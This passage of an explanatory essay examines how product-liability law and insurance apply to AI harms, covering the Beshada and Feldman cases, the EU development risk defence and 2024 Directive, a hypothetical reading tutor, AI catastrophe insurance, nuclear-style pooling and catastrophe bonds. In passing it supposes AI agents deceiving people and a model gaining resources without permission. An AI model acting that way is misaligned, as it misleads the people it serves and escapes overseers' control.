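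The judges reasoned that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, not the conduct of its maker. New Jersey courts already asked whether a maker who knew everything discovered about the product by the time of the trial would have acted reasonably in selling it without a warning. What the real maker could have known was irrelevant. The judges also quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a company that must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered should not also pay for an equal danger that nobody could have discovered.

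The court then gave three practical reasons. One was that a maker can insure itself and add the premium to its prices, so that the people who profit from the product and those who use it share the cost of the injuries. The makers objected that they could not adjust a price for a hazard nobody had predicted, and that everyone would pay higher premiums as a result. The court saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost to leaving all of it with sick workers.

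The court's second reason was that scientific knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. Makers will look harder for hazards if they have to pay for the ones they failed to discover. Finally, the court wanted to avoid trials in which each side hires experts in the history of science to speculate about what could have been known in a particular year, and what the industry would have learned by then if it had spent a proper amount on research.

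The case was an odd basis for such a broad rule about unknowable hazards, because the danger of asbestos may have been known for decades. A federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could have known of it by the mid-1930s, and the New Jersey judges did not decide whether that was true.

The New Jersey Supreme Court returned to the question two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her an antibiotic called Declomycin when she was a small child, and it turned her teeth grey. The maker, Lederle, argued that it had not known of this side effect when it wrote its literature for doctors. The court wrote that a warning of some unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and held that a maker must warn only of dangers it knew about, or should have known about from information it could reasonably have obtained.

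The court restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it, which in practice meant limiting it to asbestos. That December, the New Jersey Supreme Court noted in an order, *Matter of Asbestos Litigation Venued in Middlesex County* (1984), that *Beshada* still applied to all pending asbestos cases. The asbestos makers complained that this singled them out, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey found no violation of their right to equal protection (*In re Asbestos Litigation*, 1986).

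*Feldman* still left victims better off than under ordinary negligence law. The manufacturer must prove that information about the danger was unavailable, because it is the expert and often does its own testing. Courts hold it to the knowledge of an expert in the field, and it may have to warn customers after enough complaints from doctors or consumers, even before scientists have settled the question. It may also have to warn existing customers about dangers it discovers after the sale. Lederle had proposed a warning about stained teeth to the Food and Drug Administration in November 1962, then sold Declomycin without one for most of 1963. The court ordered a new trial.

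*Feldman* also suggests that such trials would be more manageable than *Beshada* claimed. The experts argued over a handful of articles with known publication dates, including a 1959 report that 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis had dark teeth after massive doses of drugs from the same family. They disagreed about what Lederle should have concluded, but a jury could follow the argument. A trial about an AI model would probably involve more papers and a much shorter period, since a few months can change what researchers know.

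### The foreseeability limit in American law

The American Law Institute adopted *Feldman*'s general approach in its 1998 restatement of products liability. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reproduces section 2 of the restatement. That section keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, but treats a design or warning as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm".

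Courts were moving the same way. Massachusetts had based its own hindsight rule partly on *Beshada*, but its highest court abandoned the rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998, available on Justia), a case about silicone breast implants. The judges noted that only a small minority of states still judged warnings with hindsight, and that Colorado and Louisiana had also changed course. They reasoned that the law should encourage people to do things they are able to do, and nobody can warn of a risk that nobody could have known about. They also adopted the restatement's main safeguard, under which a court treats a maker as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if the maker skipped the tests.

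*The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* (Green, 2009) generally defends the restatement's treatment of design defects, but accepts that it was a step back for anyone who wants to compensate victims and spread losses. Green also thinks the drafters might reasonably have required the maker to prove that a risk was unforeseeable. The rule itself doesn't address this, although its official commentary comes close.

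A person harmed by an AI model would probably struggle to escape the foreseeability limit by arguing that the model's behaviour was a manufacturing defect because the developer never intended it. A manufacturing defect usually makes one item different from the rest of the batch, whereas every copy of a model is the same, so most courts would probably treat the behaviour as a matter of design. It would also be hard to argue that models this unpredictable should not be on sale at all. According to the restatement's commentary, courts have generally left such decisions about widely used products to legislatures and agencies.

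### Europe's development risk defence

The European Community's Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It also gave them a development risk defence. A producer could escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, could not have revealed the defect. Member governments could not agree on this defence, so the Directive let each country drop it. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, while Spain dropped it for food and medicines.

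After legislators had decided who should pay for an unknowable hazard, judges still had to decide which hazards were unknowable. Britain's statute excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice agreed that the test was objective. Producers would be judged against the most advanced knowledge in the world, provided it was accessible at the time, rather than the habits of their industry. The Court nonetheless dismissed the case because nothing showed that British judges would read the statute any other way.

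The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European producer could hardly be blamed for missing it. AI researchers post most of their papers online, where any developer can find them within hours, so this exception would seldom help developers. But it could cover a hazard that a rival laboratory had discovered and kept secret.

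An English judge narrowed the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, most of them before any test could detect the virus in donated blood. The blood authorities argued that nobody could have discovered which bags carried it. Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument because doctors knew that some blood was infected. He held that once people know of a risk, a producer cannot use the defence merely because it cannot tell which items are affected.

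This reasoning would exclude many AI accidents from the defence. A developer that knows its agents sometimes deceive people could not defend itself by showing that it was unable to predict which person an agent would deceive, or when. In the ambulance example, the developer would have to argue that false road reports were a new kind of hazard, and the family would reply that they were another instance of a known one, like the infected bags. Courts applying European law would therefore still have to decide how specifically to describe the harm, although the developer has to prove its case.

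### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 text and defines software as a product, a classification American courts are still debating. The explanatory recitals in *Liability for defective products* (2024) add that this includes software used over the internet, and that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

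A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This is close to Abungu's argument that developers chose unpredictability in exchange for performance. However, a recital guides judges without binding them as an article does.

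The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has more help than before. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely. Companies can rebut these presumptions, but cannot exclude their liability by contract.

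The European Union kept the development risk defence, under which a company must now prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while the product was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A model that runs on the developer's own servers stays within the developer's control for as long as people use it, so the developer must keep up with what researchers learn after release. The developer also cannot use the separate defence that the defect arose only after the product went on sale if the cause was software it still controlled.

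Under the Directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for data they use even partly for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed, and neither could a customer who lost only money. The Directive does not cover free, open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially, so some open-weight models may be exempt. Most claims expire ten years after release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

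Countries that had already dropped the defence may keep their rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December. Others can still drop it, but only for specific categories of product, in the public interest, and no further than that interest requires. A government could drop it for children's AI companions, for example, but would first have to send its proposal to the Commission and wait up to six months.

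Every member state was supposed to write the Directive into national law by 9 December. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey, counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, and some of these may have passed their laws since. Delay can harm victims because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to rely on the old national law and hope that judges interpret it in line with the new text.

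The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a model released that November is still covered by the 1985 rules. But under the recitals, a substantial update counts as a new release, and few frontier models go long without one.

### A reading tutor that makes children dizzy

Suppose a developer launches an AI tutor in January 2027 that reads aloud with children. In training, the model learned to pause in an unusual rhythm because children answered faster when it did. After several weeks of daily use, the rhythm permanently damages a few children's sense of balance. Nobody had ever suggested that the timing of speech could do this. In March 2028 a neurologist publishes a study demonstrating the effect, and in September the developer changes the voice.

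Three children are hurt. Mia used the online tutor in 2027. Leo began using it in April 2028, a month after the study came out. Ada began using a toy owl that same month. The owl, which the developer sold in 2027, has the same voice as the tutor but no internet connection, so the developer cannot update it.

Mia would probably receive no compensation in most American states, even if their courts treated the tutor as a product. This is because the risk was not foreseeable, and no reasonable developer would have tested children's balance before releasing a reading tutor. Leo has a better claim, because by then the developer should have known about the study and warned users. Ada might succeed too, since the duty to warn can continue after a sale.

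In a European country that has kept the defence, Mia's case depends on what counts as being able to discover a defect. If the neurologist used balance tests that doctors had used for decades, anyone could have run the same study in 2026. The court in *Beshada* defined a knowable hazard as one that a scientist could have found with the tests of the time. Under that definition, the developer pays. But if a court requires some accessible research that pointed to the danger, as Tesauro's example suggests, the developer wins.

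Leo's case is much easier in Europe. The developer still controlled the online tutor when the study appeared, so the defence fails, and Leo need not show that the developer was slow to react. The developer might argue that it can choose the date of release because the Directive joins the two periods with "or", but that would make the words about control pointless. Mia's lawyers might argue that the defence fails for her as well, because the hazard became discoverable while the developer still controlled the tutor, even though she was already ill by then. A court would probably reject this too, since it would almost eliminate the defence for online products.

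Ada is in the same position as Mia, because the owl left the developer's control in 2027. She could still sue under her country's ordinary negligence law for the failure to warn.

| Child | *Beshada*'s rule | Restatement, section 2, with a duty to warn after sale | EU Directive with the defence | EU Directive without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, online tutor, before the study | Developer pays | Developer probably does not pay | Depends what "discovered" means | Developer pays |
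| Leo, online tutor, after the study | Developer pays | Developer pays if it should have warned by then | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Ada, toy owl, after the study | Developer pays | Developer pays if it should have warned buyers | Same as Mia | Developer pays |

The new Directive therefore helps most when people are hurt after a hazard is discovered but before it is fixed. It offers the first victims of an unknown hazard much less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

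### Rewarding research into hazards

Mia's claim raises the main objection to *Beshada*: making the developer pay cannot lead it to take a precaution nobody could have thought of. The usual reply is that the developer could have done more research. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Steven Shavell, 1992) models a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its activity is before deciding how much care to take. In the model, strict liability leads the company to make the right choice because it bears the cost of the research, the precautions and any harm. Under negligence, the result depends on how courts define reasonable care, especially whether they fault a company for failing to investigate.

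Suppose the tutor's developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its product has a hidden hazard that would cause $200 million of harm. A $5 million trial with medical check-ups would reveal any such hazard, and removing it would cost $20 million.

- Without the trial, the expected harm is 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million.
- With the trial, the expected cost is $5 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $7 million.

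A developer that has to pay for every hazard will run the trial, because doing so saves it $13 million. But if a court would excuse it for a hazard it never looked for, it saves $7 million by skipping the trial. This defence also penalises developers for investigating, because one that finds the hazard can no longer call it undiscoverable.

The restatement's safeguard removes much of this problem. If the trial counts as reasonable testing, the developer is liable for whatever it would have revealed, and so has reason to run it. A foreseeability limit weakens the incentive only for research that no court would demand, such as inventing a new way to detect what a model has learned. But frontier AI needs that research most, because existing tests miss so much. The argument in *Beshada* on this point is therefore stronger for AI than it was for asbestos, whose makers may have ignored what doctors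 already knew.

Shavell's result assumes that the company knows the odds of what its research might find, such as the 10 percent in the example. A developer facing a truly unknown type of harm doesn't know those odds. It may still know that earlier models have surprised their makers. That is a reason to spend something on open-ended research, but the developer can't use it to calculate how much.

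An insurer cannot price a hazard that nobody has imagined, but it may be able to price unforeseen hazards as a group. If five of every thousand new household products had a hidden defect costing $100 million, an insurer could charge each maker $500,000 plus expenses without knowing which five were defective. The court in *Beshada* relied on this idea when it predicted that prices would come to include the cost of insuring against unknown defects. This method works when there are many products with long records and unconnected failures, but there are only a few frontier models, each with a short record, and millions of people may use the same one.

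When one hazard affects a whole industry, as asbestos did, spreading the loss through the manufacturer can fail because the loss exceeds what the manufacturer can pay. Johns-Manville, facing thousands of claims, filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the decision in *Beshada*. The trust that later took over those claims could pay victims only a fraction of what their claims were worth.

Some writers would therefore spread the cost more widely. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that neither the nature nor the probability of many AI harms can be known in advance, and that private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and harm is easy to measure. For other harms, Tran considers pooled compensation funds modelled on those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, also favour strict or no-fault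 schemes where nobody can trace a harm to a particular human decision. The European Union's Directive lets governments use such funds, preferably financed without public money, to compensate victims who cannot recover from anyone.

A fund could pay Mia without a trial about what neuroscientists knew in 2027. But if every developer paid the same levy, none would save money by doing more research than its rivals. Dropping the defence that nobody could have known of the hazard, for products like the tutor, would preserve the incentive to do that research, and a developer of any size could afford to compensate a few children. The fund would be more useful for a hazard that hurt so many people at once that the developer went bankrupt.

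## Can the risk of an AI catastrophe be priced?

Anyone who runs a compensation fund for AI disasters, or sells insurance against them, has to decide how much each developer should pay. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it told investors that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the largest disasters, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

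### What an insurer needs

Whether a risk can be insured depends mainly on four conditions. The insurer needs data on past losses or a credible model to estimate its claims. The losses must not all occur at once, and the largest possible loss must be limited. The insurer also needs some control over its customers, because people with insurance have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

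Ordinary AI errors nearly meet the condition about evidence. An insurer can test a model much as the airline sampled its chatbot's conversations, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using the test scores where claims records are scarce. Claims records also go out of date quickly. That report estimates that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year.

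No existing test measures how likely an AI catastrophe is. A tester can measure whether a model gives useful answers about pathogens, but not how many people will try to start a pandemic with its help, or how many will succeed.

Losses that happen at the same time are a problem for insurers even when they come from ordinary errors. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million to an AI error. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, payouts will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million in premiums and reserves is almost always enough.

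Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and one flaw would hit them all in the same year. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs about $9 billion from investors on top of its premiums. If they want 8 percent a year for risking that money, the premium for each business rises from about $107,000 to about $830,000, although no business has become more likely to suffer a loss.

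*Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that more than 80 percent of deployments use models from three companies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

An insurer can limit its losses by capping what a policy pays, but this does not limit the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of health-related losses in the United States alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most insurance any company can buy at $20 billion, which would have covered about 0.2 percent of those losses.

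Insurers limit carelessness by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing cover to those who skip basic precautions. To do this, they need to know which precautions work, and most of the people who know this about frontier models are employed by the developers. Insurers may also be too trusting of businesses that use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

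Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters reasonably well when they knew what to look for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how life insurers, who had modelled pandemics for years, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

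Insurers know to look for an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, which makes it more like the pandemics that life insurers had modelled. They might cover it at a cautious price and with a low limit. A type of harm that nobody has imagined is more like the attacks of 2001, and insurers could be covering it now without charging for it.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most insurance against AI losses is accidental, because it comes from ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90 percent of the AI risk they carry, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* story from October 2026.

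Insurers have started to remove cover for harms caused by generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains how they differ. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the shop's insurer has added the broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, the shop has no cover for her claim. A narrower exclusion, CG 40 48, removes cover only for harms such as defamation and false advertising, so the policy could still pay for her injury.

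Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout as limited. Some exclusions are broader than Verisk's. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article from aicentral, quotes wording from the insurer WR Berkley that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a backward step, and will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

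Specialist AI insurance policies fill only part of the gap. Munich Re sells one that covers model errors up to $50 million. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. If insurers read this last exclusion strictly, it could remove most coverage for frontier models, since even their developers cannot fully explain them.

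The developers have far less insurance cover than they might need. In October 2025, Ferra.ru's *OpenAI и Anthropic воспользуются средствами инвесторов для урегулирования исков*, a Russian news report, put OpenAI's cover at $300 million at most and said the company was considering setting up its own insurance vehicle. Anthropic was using some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. That settlement is five times the highest estimate of OpenAI's cover. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the *Journal* that billions of dollars of cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", though the largest developers would buy it.

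Large developers can pay for most accidents without insurance. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The lack of insurance matters most for smaller developers, and for catastrophes that would ruin even the largest.

More insurance claims may not help insurers price the risk of an AI catastrophe. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that AI incidents so far mostly involve misinformation and that lawsuits are concentrated in intellectual property. An insurer could learn a lot about defamation and copyright from such cases without learning how likely a model is to help someone release a virus.

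### The nuclear precedent

American electricity companies had a similar problem in the 1950s. Most would not build nuclear plants without affordable liability insurance, and insurers had no record of commercial reactor accidents to work from. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped liability for any one accident at the combined $560 million.

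Congress later shifted most of the government's share to the industry. The operator of a large plant now buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to a maximum for each reactor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts these contributions at about $13 billion in total, but an inflation adjustment in 2023 raised them to more than $15 billion. Together with the operator's own insurance, that makes over $15.5 billion.

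The owners pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident happens. After a $3 billion accident, the operator's policy would pay $500 million, and the owners of roughly 95 reactors would pay about $26 million per reactor to cover the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as a third layer above these two, but the act sets no money aside for that layer. It caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to decide what else to do for the victims.

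The act also simplifies lawsuits. The insurance covers anyone who may be liable, including the companies that designed and built the reactor, so victims do not have to work out whose policy should pay. After the most serious releases of radiation, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault.

The largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The shared layer paid nothing, and regulators decided that the accident was not serious enough to trigger the special rules on fault, so it tested only the cheapest part of the scheme.

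### Did insurers make nuclear plants safer?

Insurers tried to tell safe nuclear plants from dangerous ones. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the operators' liability cover, inspects each site and adds a surcharge if it finds problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings correlate with government inspection reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

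Insurers may also have judged the danger of nuclear accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. An official study had estimated once in 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident every four years, and the official estimate implies one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

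This is encouraging for pricing AI risk, because the insurers reached their figure with hardly any accidents to learn from. But premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so the study may have overstated what insurers expected. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, which suggests the true rate later fell well below 1 in 400.

None of this shows that insurers made the plants safer. Their ratings agree with the government's partly because both inspected the same equipment. Federal regulators could also refuse a licence or shut a plant down. The shared layer gives owners a reason to care about each other's safety, since all of them pay for one company's disaster. The industry also owns a mutual insurer, a company that belongs to its policyholders, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes as critical to how nuclear operators police one another. Insurance probably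 helped, but the industry already had strict ex ante regulation.

### Adapting the scheme to AI

Cristian Trout has done the most to apply this precedent to AI. He wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and was lead author on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if governments made it compulsory.

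Trout's 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that frontier developers bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes and be required to insure against it. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a software company, which builds a system that an electricity supplier uses to run its grid, and the system causes a vast blackout. Victims could sue only the developer, whose liability would be capped at a fixed amount. Insurers would put all their money behind one policy instead of splitting it among three.

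A drawback of exclusive liability is that victims could not sue the electricity supplier even if it had ignored warnings. The developer might use its contracts to recover what it paid, but it would have to write those terms in advance and monitor how its customers' customers behave.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout considers when compulsory insurance would make companies more careful, despite moral hazard. He thinks it could do so for catastrophic risks, because developers are racing for market share and their founders tend to be overconfident. But he expects a broad requirement to achieve little. If thousands of companies had to buy $100 million of cover, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn about the remaining risks from claims.

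Trout prefers to require insurance only from the few leading developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, as OpenAI has considered doing, because a subsidiary has little reason to challenge its owner.

He also favours strict liability because it gives insurers more reason to prevent accidents. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Under strict liability, it saves money only if accidents are fewer or less severe.

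Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that they would charge an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would offer very little above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, if it were available. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a pool if the developers do not.

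For a rich developer, $2 billion of cover would add little to what victims could recover, since it is only about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic, for example, has on hand. The main benefit would be that someone outside the company would have the right to inspect it and a lot of money to lose.

### The government as insurer

When a disaster is too large for any insurer to cover, taxpayers usually pay for it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that each developer pay the government a fee whenever it trains a model above a certain size, and that the government cover the uninsurable part of any disaster. For example, if a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

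He criticises the fees the government charged nuclear operators because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout's fees would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks each expert for an estimate and for a prediction of what other experts will say. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

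reward = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 40 percent of experts put a risk above 1 percent, but experts had predicted that only 25 percent would. Those who put it above 1 percent score log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47, and the rest score log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its fee. It could also exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models, but Trout relies on independent experts to outnumber the developers.

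Even a perfect survey would measure only what experts believe, so the government would face the same very wide range of estimates as a jury setting Weil's near-miss damages. The scheme does have one advantage over those damages, because the developer learns the price before training the model and can decide whether the model is worth that price.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through a formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. The government adds nothing if one developer gives $9 million, but adds $18 million if three developers give $3 million each, bringing the total to $27 million. Developers would therefore gain by paying for research that all of them can use, although they could also collude to collect the subsidy.

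### Catastrophe bonds

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. They receive high yearly payments, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil estimate that investors in AI bonds would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want another four to six times that amount as compensation.

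Suppose five developers sponsor a $400 million bond, and investors demand five times the expected loss on top of the loss itself:

- Yearly rate: 2% + (5 × 2%) = 12%
- Yearly payment to investors: 12% × $400 million = $48 million

The bond covers damages above $1 billion that a court awards against any of the five. After three years, one developer's model causes a blackout, and a court awards $1.3 billion. The developer pays the first $1 billion and the bond pays the remaining $300 million. Investors get back the other $100 million. They have also received $144 million in payments, so they lose $156 million overall, ignoring interest.

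If the court had awarded $20 billion, the bond would have paid its full $400 million and the developer would have owed the remaining $19.6 billion. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still be small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

The bonds are intended at least as much to prevent a catastrophe as to cover its damage. A developer with a poor safety rating from an independent assessor would pay more, much as a company with a poor credit rating pays more to borrow. To sell the bonds, developers would have to accept audits and publish information about their risks.

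The bond also needs a rule for when it pays. Paying only after a court award is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but someone must choose in advance an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. If the event is too specific, the bond will not pay for an unknown type of harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event triggers a transfer of money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it.

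They argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they did not understand the product, or because an AI disaster would hurt their technology shares at the same time. A successful sale would also reveal little. If any covered disaster would use up the whole bond, investors receiving 12 percent a year would break even at a 12 percent yearly chance of disaster. The sale would show that they thought the chance was lower than that, but not whether they thought it was 2 percent or 0.02 percent.

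### Where the comparison with nuclear power breaks down

Insurers of nuclear reactors in 1957 had few accidents to study, but they had a great deal of engineering knowledge. Engineers could test pumps and valves separately and calculate how a failure would spread. A reactor also runs for decades with much the same design, so an inspection remains useful for years, and the industry built up a large record of minor faults. Frontier AI models, by contrast, are replaced within months, and nobody can yet calculate how a model will fail by examining its parts.

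The cap raises a different objection because it subsidizes risk-taking. Suppose a developer with $131 billion has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Without a cap, its expected liability is $100 million. With a $15 billion cap, that falls to $15 million, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $85 million. The same cap would make no difference to a developer with only $10 billion, because bankruptcy already limits what it can pay.

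A government can charge for the protection it gives. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue, whereas the federal programme that has supported terrorism insurance since the 2001 attacks is a straight subsidy and appears to have encouraged moral hazard. But a fee removes the subsidy only if it reflects the risk, and nobody knows how large that fee should be for AI.

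A price based on guesses may also make people feel safer than they are. The *Journal* reports that insurers sell specialist policies to major developers partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk. But a $50 million policy shows only that an insurer was willing to risk $50 million. Selling it could make sense even if the model had a serious chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, because the insurer would still owe no more than $50 million.

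These objections are strongest against treating an insurance price as a measurement, but a rough price can still be useful. Developers now pay almost nothing in advance for the risk of a catastrophe, which is very unlikely to be the right amount. A premium that grew with a developer's operations would at least discourage it from expanding too quickly, even if the insurer could not judge how careful the developer was.

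### What courts could create

Judges could impose strict liability for AI catastrophes, but most of the other proposals need legislation:

| Proposal | Could a court create it? | What a statute would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, if judges decided the activity was abnormally dangerous | Which activities and harms it covers |
| Exclusive liability with a fixed cap | No | Who pays, how much, and who is immune |
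| Compulsory insurance | No | Which developers need it, how much, and from whom |
| Government insurance with fees | No | The fees, the payouts and the agency in charge |
| Voluntary bonds or a mutual | No need, since companies can agree to them | Only whether to make them compulsory |

A legislature can limit what victims recover, even for an enormous accident. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents, partly because Congress had promised to act if damages exceeded the cap.

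Courts can also make insurers pay for AI accidents without any new scheme, by interpreting existing policies. Judges usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. During the pandemic, many insurers believed their business policies excluded losses from disease, and courts ruled against them. Many policies still neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, so a ruling after a large accident could make insurers pay for losses they had never charged for. Victims of that accident would benefit, but insurers would probably respond as they did after the 2001 attacks, by excluding the risk from new policies or charging far more for it.

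## Do courts or legislatures handle new hazards better?

A legislature that writes a detailed rule about an AI hazard works out most of what the law requires before it knows how many cases will arise. If it leaves the hazard to the courts, lawyers and judges have to do much of that work again in each case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases a theory of lawmaking on this difference. It defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards which speeds were excessive.

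Kaplow concludes that lawmakers should settle the content of the law in advance if similar situations will be frequent, and leave it to courts if they will be rare. Suppose a rule about how chatbots must respond to suicidal users costs $10 million to write, and deciding each case under the general duty of reasonable care costs $1 million. If the rule makes cases almost free to decide, it pays for itself after ten cases, but new technology may make it obsolete before then. If it stays useful for two years, it saves $8 million at four cases a year, which is less than it cost to write, and $20 million at ten cases a year.

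A rule also saves money for companies that never go to court, because learning what it requires costs less than predicting what a jury will call reasonable. If 500 businesses would each pay $40,000 for legal advice about the standard but almost nothing for advice about the rule, the rule saves about $20 million more. Kaplow also expects people to follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires.

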